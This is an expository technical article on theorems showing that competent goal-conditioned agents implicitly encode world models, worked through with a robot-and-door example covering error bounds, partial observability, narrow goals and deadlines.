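# World-model necessity theorems under partial observability and for bounded agents

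## What the theorems claim and the terms they use

World-model necessity theorems are mathematical results about what an agent must contain to be good at many things. In this literature, an agent is anything that picks actions in response to what it has observed, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or a language model operating a computer. A world model is a set of predictions about what each action would lead to. Engineers have long known that an accurate world model makes competent behaviour possible, since a system that can predict the results of its actions can search for a plan. Necessity theorems prove the converse, that if an agent is competent, which an observer can measure from outside, it must contain a world model.

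*General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the best-known of these theorems. If an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, and its success rate is not too far below the best achievable, then the probabilities that govern its environment can be calculated from its choices. An experimenter can do this by giving the agent various goals, recording its first action for each, and doing some arithmetic, without examining its internals.

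Richens and colleagues contrast their result with Rodney Brooks's slogan that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot can look at the world whenever it needs to and so has no use for an internal copy. One case that supported Brooks was a vehicle that the US defence research agency DARPA funded in the early 1980s to drive itself along a paved road. The first designs built a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and planned a path through it, but they failed because nobody could get accurate models from the camera images. Two later teams succeeded without the model, using software that picked out the road region in each image and steered to stay on it. Brooks may not have meant to reject representation entirely. The historical study *Intelligence without Representation* quotes his remark that critics often took his paper to advocate "absolutely no representation".

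*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the opposing tradition of model-based control, in which engineers use a model of a system's dynamics to predict the consequences of actions and to plan. On their conference poster, Richens and colleagues credit explicit models with formal planning, safety, transfer to new tasks and learning from fewer samples. They list two drawbacks: explicit models require extra computation at the time of acting, and a model of a complex environment can be prohibitively hard to learn. They also name highly competent systems that engineers trained without an explicit model, such as the robot controllers PaLM-E and RT-2. If the theorem applies to such systems, training without an explicit model only partly avoids these drawbacks, because a model-free agent that became general enough would have had to learn the model anyway.

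### Environment, goals and agent

Suppose a robot at a door is either outside or inside, and it has two actions, push and go back. From outside, a push gets it inside with probability 0.3 and leaves it outside with probability 0.7. Going back from inside always puts it outside. Pushing from inside or going back from outside changes nothing.

This plain door is a *controlled Markov process*: a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state s and action a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A controlled Markov process is a Markov decision process without the reward function and discount factor. Richens and colleagues also assume that the process has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities stay the same over time, and that every state can be reached from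 every other by some sequence of actions. These conditions are standard, and the plain door meets all of them.

A *history* is the record of states and actions so far, ending in the current state, such as "outside, push, outside, push, inside". A *goal-conditioned policy* is a rule that maps a history and a goal to an action. Richens and colleagues assume that the policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action. They also assume that the agent sees the state.

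For goals they use a fragment of linear temporal logic, a notation in which computer scientists specify what a system should do over time. A basic goal consists of a set of acceptable state-action pairs together with one of three operators:

- *now*: the current state and action belong to the set;
- *next*: the state and action one step later belong to it;
- *eventually*: the state and action belong to it at some point, present or future.

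The choice of operator greatly affects the best chance of success. A robot that starts outside has at most a 0.3 chance of achieving "next, inside", but it can achieve "eventually, inside" with probability 1 because it can keep pushing until the door opens.

Basic goals combine into sequences, in which the agent must achieve each sub-goal before the next. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives the cleanest definition. When a sub-goal has the operator "eventually", the rest of the sequence is timed from the *first* moment the agent satisfies it. So the sequence "eventually push from outside, next be inside" has a best success probability of 0.3, because the first push has to work. If the robot could fail and push again, it would succeed with probability 1 at any door that sometimes opens, so its success wouldn't show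 how often this door opens.

Longer sequences work the same way. "Push and get in, then push again and fail" has a best success probability of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, as does the reverse order. Sequences can also be joined by "or", and the agent then succeeds if it completes any of them. Joining the two orders gives the goal "exactly one of the first two pushes works", with a best success probability of 0.42. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, here four (two pushes and two outcomes). Its *width* is the number of alternative sequences, here two. A *trial* is one visit to the state-action pair under test, here a push from outside.

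An agent's competence is measured relative to the best possible policy. The agent has *failure rate* δ on a goal if its probability of success is (1 − δ) times the best achievable one. With a failure rate of at most 0.1, the robot must achieve the two-push goal with probability at least 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.378. Because the measure is relative, it is stricter than it looks on hard goals. If the best policy succeeds one time in a thousand, an agent that never succeeds has a failure rate of 1. Richens and colleagues call an agent "bounded" if its failure rate is at most a stated δ on every goal up to a stated depth n. *Regret-bounded* is the safer term, because "bounded" could be misread as referring to limits on computing power, which the definition does not include.

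Zhu complains that people apply the term "world model" to predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly, to mean an approximation of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) with a known limit on its error. An internal map of the current state, such as the positions of the pieces on a game board, would not qualify, because it does not predict what any action will do. For the plain door, one transition probability is 0.3 and the rest are 0 or 1, so a world model is just an estimate of the 0.3.

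### Theorem 1

Suppose the environment meets the conditions above and a deterministic agent has a failure rate of at most δ, with δ below 1, on all goals of depth up to n, where n is greater than 1. Write p for any one of the transition probabilities. Then the agent's policy alone fixes an estimate p̂ of that probability, and the error satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Richens and colleagues give a single procedure that computes the estimate for any agent and environment the theorem covers. A test with N trials takes goals of depth 2N + 1, because each trial uses two sub-goals (make the attempt, get the outcome) and the sequence needs one more at the start. For the push at the plain door, with p = 0.3, the bound is as follows.

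| Depth n | Trials | Error bound, δ = 0 | Error bound, δ = 0.1 | Error bound, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 | 0.145 | 0.153 | 0.458 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.145 |
| 2,001 | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.046 |

Greater depth can make up for a low success rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate on goals of depth 201 determines the door's behaviour as precisely as a perfect agent does at depth 21. For any fixed failure rate below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the depth grows. When δ is small and n is large, Richens and colleagues have a better estimate of the error, a term proportional to δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n, so for a near-perfect agent the error shrinks faster than the table suggests. But a goal of depth 201 is a long task, with about two hundred sub-goals to complete in strict order and no second chances.

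The error bound can be too loose to capture rare events. Suppose a push had a 0.001 probability of briefly jamming the door. At depth 201 and δ = 0.1, the bound would be about 0.0033, more than three times that probability, so the theorem would not require the agent's policy to reflect that jams happen at all. Richens and colleagues likewise conclude that agents with limited horizons or imperfect success need only a sparse model that covers the common transitions.

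### What the theorem leaves out

Richens and colleagues used "need" in the title of their paper in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, but changed it to "contain" in a later version of the preprint. "Contain" fits the proof better, because the theorem is about information that someone else can extract from the agent, whereas "need" suggests that the agent consults a model. Someone can similarly work out the length of the lunar month from a printed tide table, even though the table itself doesn't calculate it.

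Richens and colleagues are explicit about this limit. They prove that the policy encodes a world model, but they do not claim that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else, or that it knows anything. Their statement that such an agent "must have learned" a model goes a little beyond the mathematics, because the premises do not include training. The theorem would apply equally to a policy that a programmer wrote by hand, if it made the same choices.

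The recovered model is an estimate of how the environment really behaves, not the agent's own picture of it. To recover the agent's own picture, Richens and colleagues have to assume instead that the agent has a model and acts nearly optimally according to that model. The same procedure then returns the agent's model, whether or not it is true. The method can also miss an agent's knowledge. An agent that represents its environment accurately but plans badly fails the competence test, so the theorem implies nothing about it. The older good regulator theorem, from 1970, uses "model" in a much weaker sense.

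Two members of the group, Richens and Everitt, had already proved a related theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They consider an agent with one fixed objective that makes a single decision, such as labelling an image, after observing some features of its environment. An outside intervention changes how some variable behaves, for example by moving an object or adding noise to a measurement. The agent is told which change has occurred and must keep its expected utility within a fixed distance of the best achievable. For almost all tasks of this kind, if an agent can do this across a large enough set of such shifts, its policies determine a causal model of the variables that affect the utility, including which variables influence which and with what probabilities. The model is exact if the agent is optimal, and for small shortfalls its error grows in proportion to the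 shortfall. Theorem 1 instead keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The causal theorem does not cover the door example, because it assumes that the decision does not act on the environment in a way that affects the utility, and pushing a door does. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to shifts takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If a state has two parts, the transition probabilities usually do not determine which part influences the other within a time step, but a causal model must specify this.

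### When the state is hidden

So far the agent has seen the full state, which few real agents do. Richens and colleagues prove their result only for fully observed environments, and they write that it is "not clear" what an agent in a partially observed environment would have to learn about the hidden variables to be equally flexible. Two harder versions of the door example show what can go wrong.

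In the *blind door* the probabilities are as before, but every observation is the same, so the robot cannot see which side it is on. It can still partly keep track, because going back always leaves it outside. After that, it is inside with probability 0.3 after one push and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 after two.

In the *latch door* the robot can see which side it is on, but the door has a latch that it cannot see. If the latch is sound, a push from outside works with probability 0.8, and if it is worn, with probability 0.2. A third action, service, replaces the latch at random: the new one is sound or worn with equal probability, and the robot stays where it is. Otherwise the latch never changes. (Without the service action a worn latch would stay worn for ever, and the environment would break the condition that every state is reachable from every other.)

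Both are *partially observable processes*, usually abbreviated POMDP (for "partially observable Markov decision process"). In Zhu's definition, there are still states, actions and transition probabilities, but after each step the agent receives only an observation, whose probabilities depend on the underlying state. A history now consists of observations and actions, and the policy can choose actions based only on that history. The latch door has four states (outside or inside, sound or worn) and two observations (outside, inside).

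The standard summary of such a history is the *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given all past observations and actions. It changes by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. The update uses the old probabilities to calculate how likely the action was to lead to each state, multiplies each result by the probability of the new observation in that state, and rescales the products to sum to 1.

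Suppose the robot is outside and has just serviced the latch, so that its belief in a sound latch is 0.5. It pushes, and finds itself still outside. A sound latch produces that failure with probability 0.2 and a worn one with probability 0.8. The new belief in a sound latch is therefore

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

Before the push, the robot's chance of getting in was 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. For the next push it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If all that matters is whether that push works, the robot should service the latch first, which brings the chance back to 0.5. The robot observes "outside" in both situations, so it could not tell them apart if it reacted to the observation alone.

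The latch door also makes it unclear what Theorem 1 should recover. At the plain door, the probability that a push gets the robot in is one number. At the latch door, it is 0.8 or 0.2 for someone who can see the latch, and 0.5, 0.32 or some other value, depending on the history, for someone who has only the history. A world model could be an account of the hidden latch or a table of predictions about what the robot will observe next (the idea behind *predictive states*). These two kinds of model can differ completely. At the blind door, every observation is the same, so anyone can predict the next one perfectly without knowing anything about the door.

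## How the proof works when the agent sees everything

The proof of Theorem 1 treats each goal as a question and the agent's first action as the answer. The method resembles asking a skilled gambler to bet on whether a number will fall above or below a line, then moving the line until she changes sides. This happens near the median, the value that splits the outcomes into two equally likely halves. Richens and colleagues choose a number whose median reveals one transition probability.

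### Building the diagnostic goal

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often a push from outside gets the robot through the plain door. (The true value is p = 0.3.) The experimenter fixes a number of trials, N = 20, and a number k, and gives the robot an either-or goal with two branches:

- *low branch*: push as the very first action, then make 20 pushes from outside, of which at most k succeed;
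- *high branch*: go back as the very first action, then make 20 pushes from outside, of which more than k succeed.

This is a *diagnostic goal* because the robot's first action reveals which of two events it treats as more likely. That action only labels the branch the robot is pursuing, so any two different actions would work. This is why the theorem needs an environment with at least two actions. It doesn't matter whether an opening push also counts as the first trial, because every push from outside has the same chance of working.

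In the notation for goals, each branch is a long list of sequences joined by "or". Each sequence fixes one order of outcomes for the 20 pushes, such as "in, not in, not in, in" and so on. "Eventually" introduces each push and "next" introduces its outcome, which gives a depth of 41. Cifuentes writes each order as a string of zeros and ones, with a one for every success. With k = 6, the low branch contains the 60,460 strings with at most six ones, and the high branch contains the rest of the 1,048,576 possible strings.

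After its first action, the robot has almost no choices left. It must push whenever it is outside and go back whenever it is inside, and the door determines how many pushes work.

### Why each branch has a binomial success probability

To use the agent's choice as evidence, the experimenter needs to know the best possible success probability on each branch. This can be hard to calculate because the agent has to return to the tested state after every trial, and the way back could be complicated in a large environment.

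At the door, a single action takes the robot back outside. For the general case, Richens and colleagues work backwards from the tested state and assign to every other state an action that has some chance of moving the agent one step closer. If the action leads elsewhere, the agent takes the action assigned to the state it lands in. Because there are finitely many states and a route back from each of them, every attempt has at least some fixed positive chance of reaching the tested state. An agent that keeps trying therefore returns with probability 1. The goals have no deadline, so it doesn't matter if this takes a very long time.

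That gives a policy that works, but another might do better. To rule this out, Richens and colleagues add an imaginary action that takes the agent straight to the tested state from anywhere. An extra option cannot lower the best achievable success probability, so the best result in the enlarged environment is an upper limit for the real one. In the enlarged environment, the chance of any particular order with r successes is p^r (1 − p)^(N − r). The original policy achieves the same probability without the imaginary action, so no policy in the real environment can do better.

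Different orders exclude one another, so their probabilities add up. There are N! / (r!(N − r)!) orders with exactly r successes, which gives

P(X = r) = N! / (r!(N − r)!) × p^r (1 − p)^(N − r).

The number of successes X in N independent attempts follows a binomial distribution. The best success probability is P(X ≤ k) on the low branch and P(X > k) on the high branch. For a given N and k, these probabilities depend only on p, so a maze with a thousand rooms and a door with two states give the same two values if the tested transition has the same p in both.

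### Finding the switch

For the door, with p = 0.3 and 20 trials, the numbers near the middle are as follows.

| k | Low branch, P(X ≤ k) | High branch, P(X > k) | Optimal first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.238 | 0.762 | go back |
| 5 | 0.416 | 0.584 | go back |
| 6 | 0.608 | 0.392 | push |
| 7 | 0.772 | 0.228 | push |

The experimenter starts at k = 0 and raises k one step at a time. An optimal robot goes back first for every k up to 5 and pushes first from k = 6 onwards. The smallest k at which the robot chooses the low branch, written k*, is therefore 6. This is the median of the distribution, and the estimate of p is k*/N = 6/20 = 0.30.

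The estimate is exact partly because 20 × 0.3 happens to be a whole number. If the door had p = 0.32, the agent would also switch at 6, and the estimate would still be 0.30. In general, the binomial median lies within 1 of the mean Np, so an optimal agent's choices determine p to within 1/N.

There must be a switch somewhere, because at k = 20 the high branch requires more than 20 successes in 20 trials, so any agent with some chance of success chooses the low branch. The experimenter can find a switch with at most five questions, rather than all 21, by halving the remaining range each time. To recover the whole model, the experimenter repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

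Richens and colleagues use two slightly different estimates. Their general error bound applies to k*/N, but their printed algorithm returns (k* − ½)/N, which is 0.275 for the door. The difference matters most for a transition that never happens. In that case k*/N is exactly 0, as the bound requires, but the printed algorithm returns 1/(2N) because it starts its search at k = 1.

### When the agent makes mistakes

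An agent with a positive failure rate δ does not have to choose the better branch every time. If it chooses the low branch, its success probability is at most P(X ≤ k). It must also be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable, and so at least (1 − δ) times what the high branch offers. The experimenter can therefore infer

- from a choice of the low branch: P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) P(X > k);
- from a choice of the high branch: P(X > k) ≥ (1 − δ) P(X ≤ k).

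An opening action that belongs to neither branch makes success impossible, and a failure rate below 1 rules that out.

Suppose δ = 0.3. At k = 4, the low branch offers 0.238, below the required 0.534, so the robot must choose the high branch. At k = 5, the low branch offers 0.416, just above the required 0.7 × 0.584 = 0.409, so the robot may choose either branch. At k = 6, the high branch offers 0.392, below the required 0.426, so the robot must choose the low branch. The robot has a free choice only at k = 5, so it switches at k = 5 or 6, and the estimate is 0.25 or 0.30.

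A robot that chose the low branch at k = 5 would have to be almost perfect from then on, because that choice alone uses up nearly all of its permitted shortfall. The failure rate covers both choosing the wrong branch and carrying out the chosen one badly, but the proof has to assume that the entire shortfall came from the choice. A robot that always chose the better branch but sometimes got stuck on its way back outside would have a positive δ and still yield a perfect estimate.

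Higher failure rates widen the range of free choices, but slowly. The last column gives the general bound derived below.

| δ | Values of k with a free choice | Possible estimates | Largest error | General bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.30 | 0 | 0.102 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.25 or 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.122 |
| 0.5 | 5 and 6 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.145 |
| 0.9 | 3 to 8 | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.324 |

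Within the free range, the agent's choices can be inconsistent. With δ = 0.5, it could choose the low branch at 5, the high branch at 6 and the low branch again at 7. The proof still works because it uses only two neighbouring choices, the high branch at k* − 1 and the low branch at k*.

### The error bound

From those two answers, a little algebra gives two conditions on k*:

P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

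For an optimal agent, the right-hand side is ½ and these conditions define the median. For other agents, they limit how far out k* can lie in either tail of the distribution.

How far is too far? The binomial distribution has mean Np and standard deviation σ = √(Np(1 − p)). The one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution, limits the probability of landing at least t standard deviations above the mean to 1/(1 + t²). If k* lies t standard deviations above the mean, then (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) ≤ 1/(1 + t²), which simplifies to t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). The lower tail gives the same limit. So k* is within σ/√(1 − δ) of Np, and dividing by N gives

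|k*/N − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) ).

The last step in proving Theorem 1 is to restate the bound in terms of goal depth instead of the number of trials. The appendix uses n for the number of trials, but the theorem uses it for the depth. If N is the number of trials and n is the depth, then n = 2N + 1, and substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives the bound of Theorem 1, including its factor of 2.

The conversion is exact for odd depths. An even depth leaves one sub-goal unused, so goals of depth 50 allow 24 trials rather than 24½. This rounding is negligible for long goals, but reading the theorem's n as the number of trials makes the bound too large by a factor of about √2.

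At depth 51 there are 25 trials. With δ = 0.1 and p = 0.3, the bound is √(0.21/22.5), or about 0.097. The true worst-case error is much smaller, at 0.02, because the only free choice is at k = 7 and the estimate is therefore either 0.28 or 0.32. The bound is this loose because Chebyshev's inequality also covers distributions with much fatter tails than the binomial.

The better estimate for small δ comes from approximating the binomial with a normal distribution, which also requires Np(1 − p) to be large. The error is then at most about

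δ √( πp(1 − p) / (8N) ) + 3/N.

For the door with 1,000 trials and δ = 0.1 this gives 0.004, compared with 0.015 from the general bound.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, also argue that the general bound is too loose for goals of moderate length. They keep the same sequences but change the question, so that the agent chooses between *exactly* k successes and *exactly* k + 1. The switch then locates the most likely count instead of the median. For δ below ½ they prove that the error is at most

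1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

With 20 trials and p = 0.3, this is 0.026 for δ = 0.01, a quarter of the 0.103 that the general bound gives. For δ = 0.3 it is larger than the general bound, 0.217 against 0.122. Neighbouring counts have similar probabilities, so a careless agent may confuse a range of counts that grows in proportion to N. With "at most k" and "more than k", the range in which the agent can choose freely grows only like √N. When divided by N, the error from this smaller range vanishes as the tests get longer, but the error from the range proportional to N does not.

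In a simulated grid world at n = 100, Lu and colleagues report a bound of about 0.053 for Theorem 1 and 0.0067 for their own result. This comparison somewhat overstates their improvement, because n is the depth in Theorem 1 but the number of trials in their proof. For goals of equal depth, the Theorem 1 bound would be about 0.037, still more than five times theirs.

### Why rare transitions may go unlearned

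If N trials are at least as likely to produce no successes as to produce any, which means (1 − p)^N ≥ ½, the median number of successes is zero. An optimal agent then chooses the low branch at k = 0, and the estimate of p is 0. With 20 trials, this happens for every transition with a probability below about 0.034. If a push jams the door with probability 0.001, an optimal agent's answers give an estimate of 0 until the test reaches 693 pushes, a depth of 1,387. A robot could pass all the shorter tests while treating the jam as impossible.

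This blind spot comes from the family of tests, though, and a different question can reveal the chance of a jam at a much lower goal depth. Suppose the robot must choose between jamming the door on its next push and getting in on each of its next six. Getting in six times has probability 0.3⁶ = 0.00073, so a robot with a failure rate of at most 0.1 has to choose the jam. If the alternative is getting in on each of its next five pushes, which has probability 0.0024, the robot has to choose that instead. These two choices put the probability of a jam between 0.0007 and 0.0027, using goals with a depth of at most 13.

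Theorem 1 assumes competence on *all* goals up to depth n, which includes comparisons like these. So the conclusion that agents with limited horizons need only a sparse model applies to agents assumed to be competent only at the goals used in the proof. Because failure is defined in relative terms, an agent that met the full assumption could not always ignore rare events, at least where the environment offers a more common event to compare them with.

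### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues call an agent *myopic* if it pursues only goals of the form "be in one of these states at the next step". In Theorem 2 of the same paper, they prove that knowing an optimal myopic agent's choices places no limit on what the transition probabilities could be. The need for a model therefore begins with goals that extend beyond the next step.

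The door example shows why. If the goal is to be inside at the next step, the best action is to push, and if the goal is to be outside, the best action is to go back. Both answers are right whether a push works three times in ten or nine times in ten, so the agent needs to know which action is better but not how likely it is to work.

The proof uses the same construction for every environment. A table lists the action that an optimal myopic agent takes for each state and each set of target states, which determines its whole policy. Suppose all actions in an environment have the same effect, so that the next state depends only on the current one. Then no action is better than another, and every possible table is optimal. The common transition probability can take any value from 0 to 1 without making any entry wrong, so it can't be recovered from the table.

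The shortest informative diagnostic goal has one trial and a depth of three. The robot can meet it either by pushing first and then failing on a trial, or by going back first and then succeeding on one. An optimal robot's first action reveals whether p is above or below ½. The myopic goal cannot reveal this because the robot's action both gives its answer and causes the outcome, so its choice compares the effects of two actions. In the diagnostic goal, the first action only gives the answer. Both branches then test the same push, so the choice compares that push's chance of success with its chance of failure.

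### What each assumption does

The theorem uses a uniform failure rate δ, and greater depth seems able to make up for any fixed δ below 1. Lu and colleagues question whether δ can stay fixed as depth grows. Suppose an agent falls short of the best possible success rate by a fraction γ on some goal, and must achieve that goal m times in a row, returning to the start in between. Its success relative to the best possible falls to (1 − γ)^m or lower. With γ = 0.05, its failure rate passes ½ after 14 repetitions. Lu and colleagues conclude that no imperfect agent can keep its failure rate below a fixed bound less than 1 at unlimited depth. Their proof covers deterministic agents that react only to the current state, and it assumes that the agent pursues each repetition exactly as it pursues the single goal. Theorem 1 allows agents to use the whole history and to treat the longer goal differently,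 so the result does not rule out every imperfect agent.

A fixed δ looks unlikely in practice. If the robot loses 1% of its remaining chance of success on every trial, then 1 − δ = 0.99^N, and the general bound for the door is 0.113 with 20 trials, 0.076 with 100 and 0.253 with 500. Beyond about 100 trials, longer tests therefore weaken the guarantee. The actual estimate may still be good if the robot's losses come from clumsy execution. In an experiment, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely on some goals.

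| Assumption | Step of the proof that uses it | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full observation | The agent recognises the tested state and can steer back to it | It may not know when to start a trial or whether the last one worked |
| Finitely many states | Every attempt to return has at least some fixed chance of success | The agent could drift away for ever |
| Communicating (every state reachable from every other) | A route back exists after every outcome | One push that broke the door for good would end the test |
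| Stationary and Markov | All trials are independent and share the same p, so the count is binomial | The median would no longer determine a single p |
| At least two actions | The opening action can label the branch | The agent could not show which branch it had chosen |
| Deterministic policy | One first action commits the agent to one branch | The agent could divide its chances between the branches |
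| Uniform δ | Every first action implies an inequality between the branches | A single careless answer could move the switch anywhere |
| Goal set (sequences joined by "or", with no deadlines) | It contains a diagnostic goal for every k, and the time spent returning costs nothing | Without "or" there would be no choice to observe; with deadlines, success would also depend on the route back |

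## What the proof asks of goals and environments

Theorem 1 relies on the variety of the goals for its information. An agent that maximises a single reward reveals much less. If a robot at the plain door reacts only to the current state, its policy for one reward is a table with one entry for each side of the door, and each entry is either push or go back. There are only four such tables, so knowing which one the robot follows provides at most two bits, while specifying the door's 0.3 to three decimal places takes about ten. The remaining information has to come from other goals, so the number and form of the goals the theorem needs are important.

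### The size of the goals

The plain door has 48 basic goals, since there are three operators and 16 possible sets of state-action pairs. These form 48³ = 110,592 sequences of three. Any collection of these sequences joined by "or" is a goal of depth 3, and the number of such collections has more than 33,000 digits. Many of these goals are impossible to achieve or equivalent to one another, but the number still grows very fast. Cifuentes describes the growth as doubly exponential in the depth.

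Theorem 1 assumes competence on all these goals, but its proof uses very few of them. For each transition, the proof by Richens and colleagues uses about as many goals as there are trials. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives the total for a whole environment as on the order of n|A||S|², where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states and n is the number of trials per transition. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions, so testing each one with 50 trials takes about 100,000 goals.

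Each goal can be extremely long in the formal notation. "Exactly 25 successes in 50 trials" becomes a disjunction of about 1.26 × 10¹⁴ sequences, which would take four million years to write down at one sequence per second. The same goal takes half a line of English. The formula is so long because that fragment of temporal logic has no way to express counting. An agent that accepts instructions in English, or goals with a built-in counter, has no special difficulty here. But an agent that reads the formula itself could never be given this goal, so its failure rate on the goal would mean nothing in practice.

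### Two sequences are enough

Cifuentes proves in Theorem 4 that goals of width 2 suffice. The agent chooses whether to aim for r successes in a row or s failures in a row, and its first action again indicates its choice. Each branch is now a single sequence, so the goal's length grows only linearly with the number of trials. The best success probabilities are p^r for the first option and (1 − p)^s for the second.

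The experimenter first tests one success against one failure, which shows whether p is above or below ½. If p is above ½, the experimenter swaps the roles of success and failure. The experimenter then tests one success against n failures. If the agent prefers the failures, p is at most of order log n / n, and the estimate is 0. Otherwise the experimenter keeps the n failures and raises r, the number of successes, one step at a time until the agent prefers the failures.

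For the plain door with n = 20, the failures have probability 0.7²⁰ = 0.00080. Five successes in a row are more likely than that (0.0024) and six are less likely (0.00073), so an optimal robot switches at r = 6. The two probabilities are equal when r/s = log(1 − p)/log p. The switch at r = 6 therefore shows that this ratio is between 5/20 and 6/20, so p is between 0.276 and 0.302.

In general the answers fix the ratio to within 1/n. Converting the ratio into a probability can magnify the error, most severely when p is small, and this is where the logarithm comes from. For an optimal agent, Cifuentes obtains an error of at most 2 log(n + 1)/n. For agents with a failure rate δ below ½ he proves the same rate of convergence, using goals about three times as deep. (The printed constants in that second part are slightly too small, because one step treats |log p| as at least 1 when it can be as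 low as 0.41. The rate is unaffected.)

He presents this as faster than Theorem 1, whose general bound shrinks like 1/√n. For an optimal agent, the comparison makes his result look better than it is, since the binomial median already determines p to within 1/n. At p = 0.3, his bound becomes smaller than the general one only at around 900 trials. The procedure also misses a wider range of rare events. With 20 trials, it returns 0 for every p below about 0.106, compared with 0.034 for the wide goals.

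His goals have an advantage when the agent makes mistakes. Each extra success multiplies the probability of the run by 0.3, so misjudging r by a few steps greatly reduces the agent's relative success rate. Even with δ = 0.9, the robot has a free choice only at r = 5, 6 and 7. This range stays about as narrow however long the test is, whereas with the wide goals it grows like √n.

### The price of narrow goals

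This precision depends on how the agent chooses between events that almost never happen. Ten successes in a row at the plain door have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶. An optimal robot would prefer 33 failures in a row to ten successes, but not 34. A robot that gets the first choice wrong achieves the goal only about two fewer times per million attempts, yet its failure rate on that goal is 0.24.

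Nobody could realistically check such a failure rate by watching the robot. The better branch succeeds about once in 130,000 attempts, so collecting a hundred successes would take 13 million attempts, and a hundred successes are barely enough to tell a 10% shortfall from chance. Training by trial and error has the same problem, because a learner rewarded only for success would hardly ever be rewarded on either branch. The wide goals are much easier to check and to train on, because their two branches cover every possible count. One branch therefore always has a success probability of at least ½, and a failure rate of 0.1 lowers the agent's successes by at least five in every hundred attempts.

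The requirement is demanding only for high precision, though. Theorem 4 assumes competence on all goals of width 2 up to the given depth, including short ones, and short runs are enough to learn a lot about this door.

| Successes in a row | Probability | An optimal robot switches between | Range for p | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 3 failures (0.343) and 4 (0.240) | 0.276 to 0.318 | 9 |
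| 2 | 0.09 | 6 failures (0.118) and 7 (0.082) | 0.295 to 0.318 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 10 failures (0.028) and 11 (0.020) | 0.288 to 0.302 | 23 |
| 10 | 0.0000059 | 33 failures (0.0000077) and 34 (0.0000054) | 0.299 to 0.303 | 69 |

Together, the first three rows place p between 0.295 and 0.302, using no event rarer than one in fifty. The last row adds little, although its events are thousands of times rarer. In the first row, a robot with a failure rate of up to 0.1 must still give the same two answers, from which the experimenter can conclude that p lies between 0.264 and 0.332. The general bound of Theorem 1 at depth 9 allows an error of 0.24.

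Richens and colleagues had already used such goals in their experiments, but did not derive an error bound for them. Their test agents had no trouble with rare events because each learned an explicit model from random exploration and used it to calculate p^n and (1 − p)^m when choosing its first action. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent built to use one, but it is weaker evidence about agents that would have to learn such preferences from experience. Increasing the depth setting beyond 50 also helped little. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 at a depth setting of 10, 0.034 at 50 and 0.031 at 600. The remaining error presumably came from the agents' own models.

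### Goals without deadlines

In both proofs the agent may take any amount of time to return to the tested state. Richens and colleagues chose "eventually" over goals with exact times because reaching a state in precisely three steps, for example, would require a high degree of control over the environment. That is a fair reason, but the proof also depends on "eventually." As Lu and colleagues state, the proof requires that the best success probability of a diagnostic goal depend only on the tested transition. A deadline breaks this property, as a small calculation shows.

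Suppose the door is sticky, so that going back from inside works only with probability q. The robot has two lamps, red and green, and its first action is to switch one on, which selects a branch without moving the robot. It must then push twice from outside. On the red branch both pushes must fail, and on the green branch at least one must work. If each push works with probability p and there is no deadline, the robot succeeds with probability (1 − p)² on the red branch and 1 − (1 − p)² on the green, so choosing red shows that p is at most 0.293.

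If the robot is now allowed only three actions after the lamp, the red branch is unaffected, because the robot is still outside after a failed push. On the green branch, a robot that gets in on its first push has only one attempt to go back, so the best success probability falls to p(1 − p) + pq. With p = 0.45 and q = 0.1, the success probability is 0.303 on red and 0.293 on green. The robot correctly chooses red, but an experimenter who ignored the deadline would conclude that p is at most 0.293.

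A generous deadline does little harm. With 50 actions instead of three, the green branch gives 0.695, compared with 0.698 without a deadline. But longer tests involve more returns, so the deadline has to grow with the number of trials.

Discounting is worse, because its effect does not fade as the tests get longer. Suppose a goal completed after t actions is worth 0.95^t. Each return then multiplies the value of a sequence by some average factor D, which is 0.95 at the plain door and 0.655 at the sticky one with q = 0.1. A sequence with r successes is worth roughly (pD)^r (1 − p)^(N − r), up to a factor that all sequences share. The agent therefore switches as if a push worked with probability

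pD / (1 − p + pD).

When p = 0.3, the estimate converges to 0.289 at the plain door and 0.219 at the sticky one as the number of trials grows. Greater depth therefore makes the experimenter more confident in a wrong value without removing the error.

The policy may well still contain the information. An experimenter who knew the discount could ask similar questions about going back and then solve for p and q together. In a large environment this would mean solving for all the transitions at once, and the error bound would need a new proof.

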